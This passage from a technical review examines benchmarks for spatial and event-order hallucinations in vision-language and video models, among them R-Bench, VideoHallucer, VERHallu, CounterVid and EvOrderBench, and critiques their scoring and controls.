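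Even the gap between left and right is weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. Sousa and colleagues also sorted questions by the first relation mentioned, so an error on a "left of" question may concern a different relation. Claude did much better when the correct answer was "yes" (87.6%) than when it was "no" (66.6%), so a different mix of correct answers in the two groups could explain part of the gap.

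Questions with longer chains of relations weren't harder. Claude got 77.7% of the questions with one relation right and 82.3% of those with several, and the average over nine models was also slightly higher for the longer questions. Sousa and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is seeing each relation correctly. But some longer questions may also allow shortcuts. A model can answer the kitten question correctly just by noticing that there are no kittens, without working out where the bread or the knife is. A fairer test of chain length would use only objects that are present and change one relation at a time.

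Some of the answers marked wrong for Claude may be due to errors in GQA's labels, as with POPE. Sousa and colleagues give no human score for these questions, so it's unclear how close to 100% a careful person would get.

### Relation benchmarks and rotated images

R-Bench, MMRel and Reefknot test relations between objects more generally. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used a selection of questions from each benchmark, after removing duplicates. The table describes these selections and illustrates each format with hypothetical items about the kitchen scene.

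| Benchmark | Questions used | Item in the same format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Bench | 3,466 yes/no | "Is the hand holding the kettle?" | Share of answers that match the label |
| MMRel | 1,632 yes/no | "Is the kettle to the left of the mug?" | Share of answers that match the label |
| Reefknot | 2,922 yes/no and 1,185 multiple-choice | "Where is the kettle: left of the mug, right of it, behind it or under it?" | Share of answers that match the label, separately for each format |

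Reefknot divides its questions into perceptual ones, about how objects are placed, and cognitive ones, about actions and interactions. GPT-5.1 got 95.4% of the cognitive multiple-choice questions right but only 74.1% of the perceptual ones, so a single score across both types can hide a high rate of position errors.

Shin and colleagues then turned every image 90 degrees clockwise and asked the same questions. The table gives accuracy before and after.

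| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Bench | 80.2% → 78.5% | 76.0% → 48.9% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
| MMRel | 89.8% → 58.8% | 90.9% → 53.3% | 64.0% → 30.5% |
| Reefknot, yes/no | 76.6% → 73.0% | 75.4% → 71.7% | 72.3% → 65.2% |
| Reefknot, multiple-choice | 88.5% → 82.6% | 86.1% → 80.9% | 80.1% → 73.3% |

The drops don't all represent hallucinations. A quarter turn clockwise moves the left side of a picture to the top, so a kettle to the left of a mug ends up above it. A model that says the kettle isn't to the left is correct about the picture as displayed, but Shin and colleagues kept the original labels and counted such answers as wrong. They argue that people mentally turn the picture upright. That is reasonable for a sideways photograph of a kitchen, but the question doesn't specify which frame of reference to use. Rotation is a cleaner test for relations such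 as "holding", which don't depend on the frame of reference.

Claude's 30.5% on MMRel is well below the 50% that random yes/no answers would give. This could happen if most of the labels are "yes" and the rotated images lead the model to answer "no", or if the scoring treats unclear answers as errors. Shin and colleagues don't report the mix of labels or the number of unclear answers.

Telling GPT-5.1 about the rotation barely helped. Turning the images upright first, with a small program that detects orientation, brought its Reefknot accuracy back to within about half a point of the original. For a camera that may be mounted sideways, correcting the image therefore works much better than describing the rotation in the prompt.

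Shin and colleagues also report that blur, noise and other image damage lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on R-Bench by 9 to 12 points. They appear to have subtracted from the wrong baseline, because those drops match a starting score of 89.8%, which is what the model scored on MMRel. Compared with its actual R-Bench score of 80.2%, accuracy fell by about two points with oversaturated colors and did not fall with blur, impulse noise or pixelation.

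### A score that stays at 64.66%

Before testing the commercial models, Shin and colleagues ran five open ones on R-Bench with the images upright and turned in each direction.

| Model | Upright | 90° clockwise | 90° counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 81.16% | 77.29% | 77.44% |
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 80.29% | 78.85% | 78.56% |
| InternVL2 8B | 79.80% | 75.36% | 75.62% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 78.02% | 72.07% | 72.65% |
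| DeepSeek-Janus 7B | 64.66% | 64.66% | 64.66% |

DeepSeek-Janus scored 64.66% whether or not the images were rotated, probably because it was not using them rather than because it is robust to rotation. That score is 2,241 correct answers out of 3,466, and a model using the images would be very unlikely to get exactly that number three times. Every other model's score changed by at least 1.4 points when the images were rotated.

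The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek-Janus gave the same answer to every question, such as "yes", and that this answer is correct for 2,241 of them. Or it may have answered from the wording alone, perhaps because a software fault kept the images from reaching it. An error in copying the results into the table could also produce the repeated score. Shin and colleagues don't comment on the repetition, and nobody can tell these explanations apart without the numbers of "yes" labels and "yes" answers.

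If the first explanation is right, the other scores on R-Bench should be compared with 64.66%, which a model could get by giving the same answer to every question, rather than with the 50% expected from random guessing. LLaMA-3.2's 81.16% would then be only 16.5 points above the baseline instead of 31. An evaluator could find out whether the explanation is right by counting the "yes" answers and running the model again on blank images.

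### Editing a model's position codes

In experiments from November 2026, Cui, Yang and colleagues looked for the source of left/right answers inside small open models whose encoders cut an image into a grid of patches (*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*). The encoder gives each patch a position code for its row and column, and the language model then adds its own position numbers to the visual tokens. The model could use either of these, or the content of the patches, to determine that an object is on the left.

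Cui and colleagues separated these possibilities as follows.

1. They asked the model a question about an image, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another.
2. They flipped the image horizontally, asked again and recorded the answer.
3. They went back to the original image and left every pixel in place, but mirrored the column codes in the encoder. In a grid with W columns, numbered from 0, a patch in column w received the code for column W − 1 − w.
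4. They checked whether the answer now matched the one for the flipped image.
5. They did the same with the language model's position numbers, leaving the encoder alone.

The test used 383 two-option left/right questions from the CV-Bench benchmark. Mirroring the encoder's codes made the model give the same answer as it gave for the flipped image on 93.2% of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B. Without the edit, answers for the original and flipped images matched on only 6.3% to 19.8% of the questions. Mirroring the language model's position numbers changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been correct for both the original and the flipped image.

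When a question has only two options, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the "mirrored" one, so Cui and colleagues tried other edits. Shifting all the column codes by half the image's width changed about 78% to 84% of the answers, but it isn't a clean control because it also reverses the order of two objects in opposite halves of the image. Random rearrangements of the columns are more informative, because some reverse the order of the two objects and others keep it. The share of answers that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the order was reversed. But 17% to 44% of answers changed even when the order was kept, so some of the effect comes from disruption alone.

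What'sUp is a stricter test because it has four answer options. Mirroring the encoder's position codes flipped 72% to 95% of the left/right answers to the opposite side, and most of the other changed answers became "on" or "under". Together, the results are good evidence that these models tell left from right mainly by using those codes. None of the models had more than eight billion parameters, so larger ones may work differently.

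### What the remaining errors have in common

The position codes evidently carry usable information, but the models still make mistakes. To find out why, Cui and colleagues compared each model's answers with those it gave when shown a blank gray image. Across the study's three core models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B), 64.3% of the errors on CV-Bench matched the blank-image answer.

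This doesn't mean that a language prior caused 64.3% of the errors, because with two options about half of the answers would match by coincidence. A prior is a more likely cause if errors match the blank-image answer more often than correct answers do. On left/right questions, 93.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's errors matched, compared with 62.5% of its correct answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 65.8% and 49.9%. Matches were no more common among errors than among correct answers for InternVL3-2B or for questions about up and down. A default answer therefore explains some left/right errors in the two Qwen models, especially the smaller one, which answered "left" to 71% of the questions although "left" was correct for 48%.

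Another check exchanged the names of the two objects in the question. This should reverse the answer, because if the kettle is to the left of the mug, the mug is to the right of the kettle. For 64% to 93% of the errors, depending on the model and the direction, the model gave the same relation both times. The models may have mixed up the roles of the two objects, failed to find one of them, or reported where the first object was in the picture without considering the second.

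### Three controls for a position test

These failures suggest adding three checks to any left/right test: mirroring the image, swapping the objects in the question, and replacing the image with a blank one. The table applies them to the photograph of a kettle to the left of a mug and shows where five imaginary models would place the kettle.

| Model's behavior | Original (correct: left) | Mirrored image (correct: right) | Objects swapped in the question (correct: right) | Blank image |
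|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the positions correctly | Left | Right | Right | Unclear |
| Always answers "left" | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Assumes kettles are to the left of mugs | Left | Left | Right | Left |
| Reports which half of the picture the first object is in | Left | Right | Left, if both are in the left half | Unclear |
| Confuses the words "left" and "right" | Right | Left | Left | Unclear |

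The first four models all get the original question right. Mirroring the photograph, as in HallusionBench, detects the model that assumes where kettles go, but swapping the objects in the question does not. The swapped question detects the model that ignores the second object, which mirroring does not. It works only when both objects are in the same half of the picture, so a test should include some photographs like that. The last model reverses its answer every time it should and would get a perfect score for consistency, so a test also has to check whether the answers are correct.

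An evaluator can combine the first three columns into one score, the share of items that a model gets right in all three versions. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, as it does on HallusionBench's question pair accuracy, while guessing scores 12.5%. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) used similar pairs on What'sUp. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of the original questions correctly. It got both versions right for 81.0% of the pairs with the names swapped and 78.3% of the pairs with the objects' positions swapped. In another of the paper's tests, two text-only models read descriptions of simple scenes and nearly always answered "left" or "above". Their accuracy was 50%, but they got none of the pairs right.

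Mirroring works only for left and right, and it reverses any writing in the picture, so the tester should avoid images with text. An upside-down kitchen looks strange, and flipping What'sUp photographs vertically left 28% to 50% of the models' "on" and "under" answers unchanged. For vertical relations, it's safer to photograph the objects in both arrangements, as Kamath and colleagues did. The question should also specify left and right as seen in the image, because "to the left of the person" can mean the person's own left.

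For the blank image, the tester should offer "unclear" as an option and count how often the model names a position anyway. A second run without that option shows which answer the model gives by default. The tester can then compare how often the model's errors and correct answers match that default, as Cui and colleagues did. The tester must also vary the order of the options. CV-Bench always lists "left" first, so a preference for "left" and a preference for the first option look the same.

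Finally, each relation needs enough questions to be scored separately. If accuracy is about 80%, getting a margin of error of ±5 points takes roughly 250 questions per relation. SpatialChain has that many for "left of" and "right of" but only 12 for "above".

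## Testing whether a model reports the order of events correctly

A test of event order can work like a position test, keeping the events the same and changing only their order. Many video questions don't test order, because a model can answer them from a single frame or from knowing how such events usually unfold. Four benchmarks published between 2024 and 2026 are designed to remove these shortcuts, but only some of their questions test order alone.

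### Shortcuts from single frames and routine knowledge

In *VideoHallucer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5, which takes images rather than video, only the middle frame of each clip and asked it pairs of questions about objects and their interactions. It answered both questions correctly for 61.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini-1.5-Pro, which could receive up to 128 frames, answered both correctly for 52%. The comparison covered objects, interactions and visual details, but not the order of events.

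Models can also answer correctly without seeing the part of a video that contains the evidence. Gong, Sun and Liu (*Beneath the Scores*, 2026) asked three open models 2,522 questions about long videos. Accuracy was 47% to 49% when the models saw only the stretch with the evidence, typically about ten seconds, and 27% to 31% when they saw an equally long stretch without it. Some of the correct answers given without the evidence were probably guesses, but others may have come from the general setting or the wording of the question.

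Routine knowledge is the part of the language prior about how events usually go. One question in the *VideoHallucer* dataset is whether, based on the video, one should fill the shells and add toppings when making beef tacos. The correct answer is "no", because Wang and colleagues cut that step from the video. A model that relies on routine knowledge will answer "yes".

Questions about which of two events came first are harder to answer from a single frame, but some still can be. In the kitchen clip, one frame shows hot water in the mug and the tea bag still in the person's hand, so the water must have gone in first. A tester can find such questions by running the whole test on single frames.

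Even when a tester asks the question in both directions, a model can answer correctly from the usual order of events without using the clip. Suppose a clip shows someone putting the tea bag in before the water, as most people do. A model that ignores the clip can still correctly answer "yes" when asked whether the bag goes in before the water and "no" when asked whether it goes in after. The model fails only if the tester uses a matched pair of clips, adding one in which the water goes in first.

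Reversing a clip's frames, as in HallusionBench, is an easy way to make a second clip with the events in the opposite order. But *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that not every event makes sense backward. If a clip of someone pouring water were reversed, the water would rise from the mug into the kettle, and a model could notice that without working out which event came first. Filming the events in both orders avoids this problem, as does joining separate clips in either order, although the joins leave visible cuts.

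### Four ways to test events

*VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) requires models to put events in order. *VERHallu* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about how events in clips from the comedy *Mr. Bean* relate to each other. The table compares these two benchmarks with VideoHallucer and EventHallusion.

| Benchmark | Size | Sample item | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer | 1,800 questions, 948 videos; 75 pairs on order | "Does [event 1] happen earlier than [event 2]?", paired with the same question using "later" | Both answers must be right (guessing: 25%) |
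| VidHalluc | 9,295 questions, 5,002 videos; 600 questions on order | Sort "cleaning the sinks" and "placing a bottle with blue liquid" | The sequence must be right (random order: 50%) |
| EventHallusion | 711 questions, 400 videos; none aimed at order | Is the car waiting in its lane for people on the crosswalk? (The car is on the crosswalk and the people are in the lane.) | The first word must match "yes" or "no"; GPT-4o judges open-ended descriptions |
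| VERHallu | 7,676 questions, 574 clips; 2,895 questions on order | "What happens after [event]?", or label two events "before", "after" or "none" | The chosen option must be right (guessing: 14.3% or 33.3%) |

VideoHallucer's pairs expose yes-bias well. On its temporal questions in 2024, Gemini-1.5-Pro got 81.5% of the true versions right but only 19% of the false ones, and it got both right for 18.5% of the pairs. It therefore seems to have answered "yes" to two contradictory questions in about 63% of the pairs. *ELV-Halluc* (2026), a benchmark for long videos, also uses pairs, to limit lucky guesses.

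### Which questions isolate order

The 75 order pairs in VideoHallucer come close to testing only whether a model gets the order of events right. Both events happen in the video, separated by at least a tenth of its length, and the two questions in each pair differ only in the order they ask about. But both questions use the same video, so a model can still answer correctly by knowing the order in which such events usually happen. A model can also fail because it doesn't recognize one of the events.

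These pairs also have little influence on the published scores. Of VideoHallucer's 200 temporal pairs, 50 concern whether an event comes at the beginning or the end of the video, 75 concern which of two events lasts longer, and the other 75 concern order. Temporal pairs are one of five equally weighted categories in the overall score, so a model that went from failing every order pair to passing them all would gain only 7.5 points.

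VidHalluc's sorting questions test whether a model recognizes two actions as well as whether it orders them correctly. Li, Im and Fazli joined two consecutive clips, named the two actions and asked the model to sort them. They instructed the model to name only one action if it detected only one, and they counted that answer as wrong. Nearly half of the wrong answers named only one action.

Reporting the two kinds of error separately would make the test more informative. GPT-4o sorted 82% of the pairs correctly in 2024. If it noticed only one action in half of its errors, then it noticed both actions in 91% of the videos and got their order right in about 90% of those (82/91). The clips keep their original order, so knowing the order in which actions usually happen may help here too. A tester could check this by having a text-only model sort the names of the actions.

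EventHallusion does the most to make a model's knowledge of what usually happens misleading, but it doesn't test order separately. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues collected videos of unusual events, such as a woman falling off a paddleboard, and asked whether a more common event had happened. They also asked about common events that were missing from ordinary videos. Huang and colleagues therefore list it among tests of fabricated content rather than of order.

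Another weakness of the yes/no questions is that, in two of the three groups of videos, they name a plausible event that didn't happen, so a model that always answers "no" would get them all right. GPT-4o scored 100% in one of these groups and 83.3% in the other. When it described the videos freely, its descriptions matched the true event only 48.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches may not be hallucinations, because a description can also fail by leaving out the unusual event.

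VERHallu covers three relations between events:

- **Temporal**: one event happens before or after another.
- **Causal**: one event brings about another. A cause comes before its effect, but the model also has to work out why the second event happened.
- **Sub-event**: one event is part of another, as pouring water is part of making tea. This depends on what contains what, rather than on which came first.

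In one *Mr. Bean* clip, someone takes the flowers out of a vase and puts meat in it. Knowing everyday routines is little help here, although the show is famous enough that plot summaries may be in the models' training data.

The 212 questions of the form "What happens after [event]?" test both whether a model knows the order of events and whether it recognizes them. The wrong options are events that the scene or the question makes plausible. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues don't say whether those events also happen elsewhere in the clip. If none of them do, a model can answer correctly by recognizing which listed event appears in the clip, without knowing when it happens.

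The classification questions name two events and ask how they are related, which comes closer to testing order alone. But "none" is the correct answer to about half of the 2,683 temporal questions, and the prompt doesn't define it. Two events in the same clip almost always have some order unless they overlap, so these questions may test whether both events happened. The answers are also unbalanced. The table's first column shows the score for answering "none" every time, calculated from the published label counts.

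| Relation | Always "none" | People | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 50.3% | 85.2% | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Causal | 81.9% | 86.9% | 30.0% | 24.5% |
| Sub-event | 66.7% | 87.6% | 40.0% | 33.5% |

On causal questions, people did only five points better than a program that ignores the video.

Almost all of the smaller open models scored below random guessing on the temporal questions, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude, but these scores don't show that the models perceive order worse than chance. Video-LLaVA, for example, had 24.9% accuracy, 24.9% precision and 50.1% recall. A model would get exactly these figures by answering "after" every time, which is correct for 669 of the 2,683 questions.

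The prompt's wording may also cause errors. It defines "before" as event B happening before event A, so a model that identifies the order correctly but interprets "before" as A happening first will choose the wrong label. A cleaner test would use only the 1,334 questions whose answer is "before" or "after" and spell out each option, such as "A happened first". Random guessing would then be correct 50% of the time.

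### Human baselines and recent scores

In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on the older benchmarks before training them on generated clips. The next table combines their results from before this training with those from Gong and colleagues and the benchmarks' own papers.

| Test | People | Best score in 2024 | Newer results |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer, all categories | 85% | GPT-4o: 53.3% | InternVL3-9B: 54.6%; Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 49.6% or 54.1% |
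| VidHalluc, sorting | 90.2% | Gemini-1.5-Pro: 83.8% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 82.7% |
| EventHallusion, yes/no | "Almost all" correct | GPT-4o: 91.9% | Not comparable |
| VERHallu, "What happens after ...?" | 92.4% | Not yet published | Gemini-3-Pro: 55.0%; GPT-4o: 36.0% |

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. On VideoHallucer, small open models have caught up with GPT-4o but remain about 30 points below people. The human score and the newer model scores combine event order with the other categories. Gong and colleagues and Poppi and colleagues report scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differ by more than four points, apparently because their setups differ.

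Models have little room to improve on VidHalluc's sorting test. People got nearly 10% of the questions wrong, which is a lot for sorting two actions. Reviewers had already corrected 68 of the 600 automatically generated answers, but some unclear clips or wrong labels may remain.

EventHallusion scores are hard to compare because evaluators combine the yes/no questions and the descriptions differently. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) pools 409 yes/no questions and 302 descriptions into one score. Scored that way, GPT-4o's 2024 result would be 73.3% instead of 91.9%. Poppi and colleagues report averages of 59.4% to 70.1% for three untrained open models, but these may not be comparable with either GPT-4o figure.

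On VERHallu, the 37-point gap between Gemini-3-Pro and people is too large to be chance, even though the model answered only 200 sampled questions of each type (a margin of error of about ±7 points). But some of the errors may be withheld answers rather than wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 28.7% on these questions, compared with 50.5% for the 7B version, possibly because it too often answers that the video is insufficient when the clip does contain the answer. When the clip didn't contain the event in question, the larger model was better at choosing that option (67.6% against 50.6%).

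### Whether the evidence is missing or unused

A model can get the order wrong because its input or visual features lack the evidence, or because it fails to use evidence it has. The evidence may be missing because the model receives too few frames. VERHallu's clips last one to two minutes, and some of the open models received only eight frames, or one every 8 to 15 seconds. But models that receive more frames don't always score higher. On VidHalluc's sorting test, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B scored 21.3% with 32 frames, while VILA1.5-13B scored 63.3% with eight.

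Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPOD*, argue that models already contain the evidence but don't fully use it. They measured how much each frame's similarity to the other frames varied in the model's middle layers. Frames at scene changes or other key moments scored about 2.8 times as high as static ones. This suggests that the models detect when something changes, but it is weaker evidence about order, because the measure ignores which frame comes first.

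Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspected that models rely on a few key frames and give little weight to the ones around them. They increased the weight of those neighboring frames in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its accuracy on "What happens after ...?" questions fell from 50.5% to 49.1%. Either the low weight on neighboring frames isn't the main cause of ordering errors, or this method doesn't correct it.

### Training on clips that differ only in action or order

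CounterVid provides better evidence about the cause because it changes the training and measures the effect. Poppi and colleagues took one frame from a real video and generated several three-second clips that start from it but show different actions. They joined these clips in different orders. The setting stays almost the same, and knowledge of routines should help little in predicting the order.

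The dataset has 26,167 training examples, about half of them on order and the rest on recognizing actions. In 30% of the examples, the video stays the same and the model learns to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. In the other 70%, the answer stays the same and the model learns to consider it more likely with the correct video than with a counterfactual one. The loss for this second kind is:

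−log σ(β[r(V⁺, Q, A) − r(V⁻, Q, A)])

Here V⁺ is the correct video, V⁻ the counterfactual one, Q the question and A the answer. The value r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function σ converts the difference in r between the two videos to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly that difference counts. The loss falls as training raises the answer's probability given the correct video relative to its probability given the counterfactual one.

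The table shows accuracy before training, after training only on preferences between answers, and after training on both kinds of example. The first three rows for each model use generated clips held out from training.

| Model and test | Before | Answer preferences only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, list the order | 16.5% | 37.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yes/no on order | 57.8% | 67.4% | 72.7% |
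| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, describe the order freely | 70.3% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VidHalluc sorting | 82.7% | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| InternVL3-9B, list the order | 13.2% | 56.4% | 61.3% |
| InternVL3-9B, yes/no on order | 53.0% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| InternVL3-9B, describe the order freely | 66.3% | 72.5% | 74.1% |
| InternVL3-9B, VidHalluc sorting | 39.3% | 83.5% | 88.8% |

Poppi and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged, so its features must already have contained enough information to answer many of the questions the models had gotten wrong. At least part of the problem was therefore in how the models used those features. The models also improved on VidHalluc's real videos, so they probably had not just learned quirks of the generated clips.

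More training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Training the same models on ordinary video captions hardly changed their scores for listing events in order (from 16.5% to 14.9% for Qwen and from 13.2% to 16.9% for InternVL3). A method that used cropped and shuffled videos as the wrong examples did no better. Clips with meaningful differences in action or order seem to matter.

It's less clear what the models learned. Training on answer preferences alone produced about two thirds to nine tenths of the gains on every test except free description. Those examples also require the model to match an answer to a video, so they may teach it to follow the order, but they could also teach it how to respond. Before training, Qwen described the order correctly 70.3% of the time but listed it correctly only 16.5% of the time, and training barely changed its descriptions. Much of its improvement in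 listing may therefore come from handling the answer format better. InternVL3's VidHalluc score more than doubled, possibly in part because it named both actions instead of one.

Poppi and colleagues attribute the errors to over-reliance on language priors, but the results don't establish that. Training could reduce errors whether they come from a prior, poor tracking of events or confusion over the format. Comparing the models' errors with their answers to a blank video, before and after training, would help distinguish a prior from the other two causes.

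The generated data contains errors. Human reviewers checked 300 examples and judged 87.8% of the labels correct, but only 81.1% of those for examples that ask for an ordered list. The benefits also vary by test. Training on both kinds of example raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's VideoHallucer average by only 1.6 points, and InternVL3-9B's score for matching captions to videos on another benchmark, TempCompass, fell from 76.7% to 69.5%.

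Real events can also overlap or happen minutes apart, unlike three-second clips joined end to end. Every sequence in CounterVid has a definite order, so training on it gives a model no examples where the frames leave the order unclear.

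## Testing whether a model withholds an order the frames do not show

*EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-VL-32B four frames from a short video in which a person opens a notebook and turns on a lamp. The early frames show the notebook closed and the lamp off, and the late ones show the notebook open and the lamp lit. No frame shows which action came first, so the correct answer about their order is "unclear", but the model answered that the lamp came on first. After receiving two more frames from the middle of the video, the model correctly answered that the notebook was opened first.

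The answer about the lamp was an order hallucination, and "The notebook came first" would have been one too, even though it was true.

### Why a forced choice rewards guessing

Forced-choice video benchmarks, such as VidHalluc's sorting test, are scored as if the frames showed the answer to every question. Suppose a test has 100 questions about which of two events came first, and the sampled frames show the order for only 50 of them. Two models answer those 50 correctly, but one withholds an answer on the rest while the other guesses. Scored against the full video, the model that guesses gets about 75% and the model that withholds gets 50%.

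*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument about language models in general. In its review of popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

Giving credit for withholding an answer can change which model scores higher. *VirtueBench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) labeled whether the frames a model received from a long video were enough to answer each question. With 64 frames, GPT-5-chat got 61.7% of the answerable questions right and GPT-4o got 45.7%. But GPT-5-chat withheld an answer on 19.8% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4o. Over all questions, GPT-4o led by about 10 points.

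In VirtueBench, a question often becomes answerable because the model receives more frames, so input length changes along with the evidence. EvOrderBench separates input length from evidence.

### Four sets of frames from one video

EvOrderBench has 579 "event families". Each consists of one recorded episode, one question about which of two actions came first, and four sets of frames.

| Set | Frames | What it contains | Correct answer for the lamp and notebook |
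|---|---|---|---|
| H | 4 | The first and last frames and two from the middle | Notebook first |
| L | 4 | Frames near the start and end only | Unclear |
| K | 6 | L plus the two middle frames | Notebook first |
| P | 6 | L plus two more frames near the start and end | Unclear |

H and L have the same number of frames, as do K and P, so a model can't use the frame count to decide whether to withhold an order. Comparing L with P shows whether extra frames change the answer when they add no useful evidence.

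Feng and colleagues count an action as shown if the frames capture either the action itself or a change that only that action could cause, such as a lamp being off in one frame and lit in a later one. A lit lamp alone isn't enough, because it may have been on before the recording started. The frames establish the order only if they show one action complete while the other has not yet happened.

By this standard, 1,189 of the 2,316 inputs establish the order and 1,127 don't. The insufficient inputs are of three kinds:

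- **Neither action shown** (277 inputs).
- **One action shown** (240 inputs).
- **Both actions shown, but not their order** (610 inputs), as with the lamp and notebook.

Claude drafted the questions and labels, and at least two people checked each one. Two annotators independently labeled 128 inputs and agreed on every label for 125 of them.

Each model answers every question twice, with the letters A and B swapped between the two actions the second time, for a total of 4,632 queries. A model that always answers "A" therefore gets exactly half of the orderable queries right.

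### Scoring related answers together

Accuracy on the insufficient inputs is easy to game. A model that always answers "unclear" gets 100% of them right, and 48.7% of all queries. Six of the 16 open configurations that Feng and colleagues tested scored below that overall. (A configuration is a model with its reasoning mode on or off.)

They therefore also score each pair of related inputs together:

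Pair score = (1 / 2N) × Σ C(H) × C(L)

N is the number of families in which H establishes the order and L doesn't. C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum covers both letter arrangements in every family. A model that always answers "unclear" scores zero because C(H) is always 0. A model that always names an order also scores zero, because C(L) is always 0.

The strictest score is the share of families in which all eight answers are correct. A model that always answers "unclear" scores 1.2%, because in seven families none of the four sets establishes the order. A model that never answered "unclear" but got every established order right could score at most 3.8%, because all four sets establish the order in only 22 families.

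*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses a different formula for the same purpose in its tests with simulated physics videos. It subtracts the rate of false withholding from the rate of correct withholding, then multiplies the result by accuracy on answerable videos. A model that always withholds has a rate of 100% for both, so it again scores zero.

### What the models did

The table gives the main results, as percentages, for 12 of the 19 configurations. "Reasoning" means the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The first three models are closed (their developers haven't released the weights) and also reasoned before answering.

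| Model | Correct when the order is shown | Withheld when it isn't | Neither action shown | One shown | Both shown without order | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7 | 96.9 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 91.3 | 98.2 | 91.5 | 88.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 95.0 | 83.3 | 91.5 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 67.5 |
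| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning | 86.6 | 81.7 | 89.7 | 73.1 | 81.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 93.3 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 52.1 | 69.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0 | 69.5 | 91.0 | 50.8 | 67.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6 | 32.9 | 74.4 | 6.5 | 24.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 56.6 | 68.3 | 86.8 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 20.0 |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 1.5 | 16.6 | 19.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 67.3 | 40.9 | 73.8 | 42.9 | 25.2 | 10.7 |
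| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 81.3 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

A test that used only inputs with a visible order would rank MiniCPM-V4.7 above Gemini 3.8 Flash. But MiniCPM-V4.7 failed to withhold an order on 78% of the inputs without one, compared with 3% for Gemini. Open configurations withheld correctly on at most 83.3% of these inputs, while every closed model did so on more than 90%.

Gemma 4 withheld an order on 68.3% of the inputs that did not establish one, but also on 31.1% of those that did, so much of its apparent restraint is a general tendency to answer "unclear".

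The last column is strict because it requires all eight answers in a family to be right, but it is less strict than it looks. Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning got 89.3% of all queries right. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten all eight right in about 40% of families (0.893⁸). It did so in 67.5%, so its errors must cluster in particular families.

### When one action is visible

Every open configuration withheld an order most often when the frames showed neither action. Qwen3-VL-32B withheld one on 74.4% of those queries, but on 6.5% when one action was visible. A frame showing one of the actions is apparently enough for the model to answer.

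Part of this difference could come from the kinds of action involved. Lifting or touching an object leaves little trace, so those actions are often missing from the frames. Feng and colleagues therefore made 1,053 more inputs from 400 of the families, changing which actions were visible while keeping the episode and question the same. When one action was visible instead of neither, the rate of correct withholding fell by 19 to 75 points for the open configurations, except LLaVA-OneVision-2, which rarely withheld an order at all. For the closed models, it fell by 4 to 9 points.

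The models often recognize that an action is missing but name an order anyway. Feng and colleagues asked some of them separately whether the frames showed each action. When only one action was visible and Qwen3-VL-32B correctly identified it, the model still gave an order 98% of the time, and 94% of those answers put the visible action first. Across the whole benchmark, the visible action actually came first in only 52.6% of the inputs that showed just one.

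Pramono and colleagues found a similar gap inside Qwen3-VL-8B. Simple classifiers trained on its internal states could often distinguish answerable physics videos from unanswerable ones, even in types of scenes not used in training. Their best score was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This score is slightly inflated because they used the test labels to choose the best layer of the model. Still, it fits the earlier finding that models' internal states could reveal a covered object when their answers did not.

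*RevisitQA* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 video models on clips in which the camera repeatedly leaves a scene and returns. The median model withheld an answer on 30.3% of unanswerable questions, and on 24.0% of those about time. It withheld much more often when the frames were blurred or otherwise poor (62.3%) than when the necessary view was missing (26.6%). RevisitQA's labels are less certain than EvOrderBench's, since two annotators agreed on only 84.4% of the items they checked.

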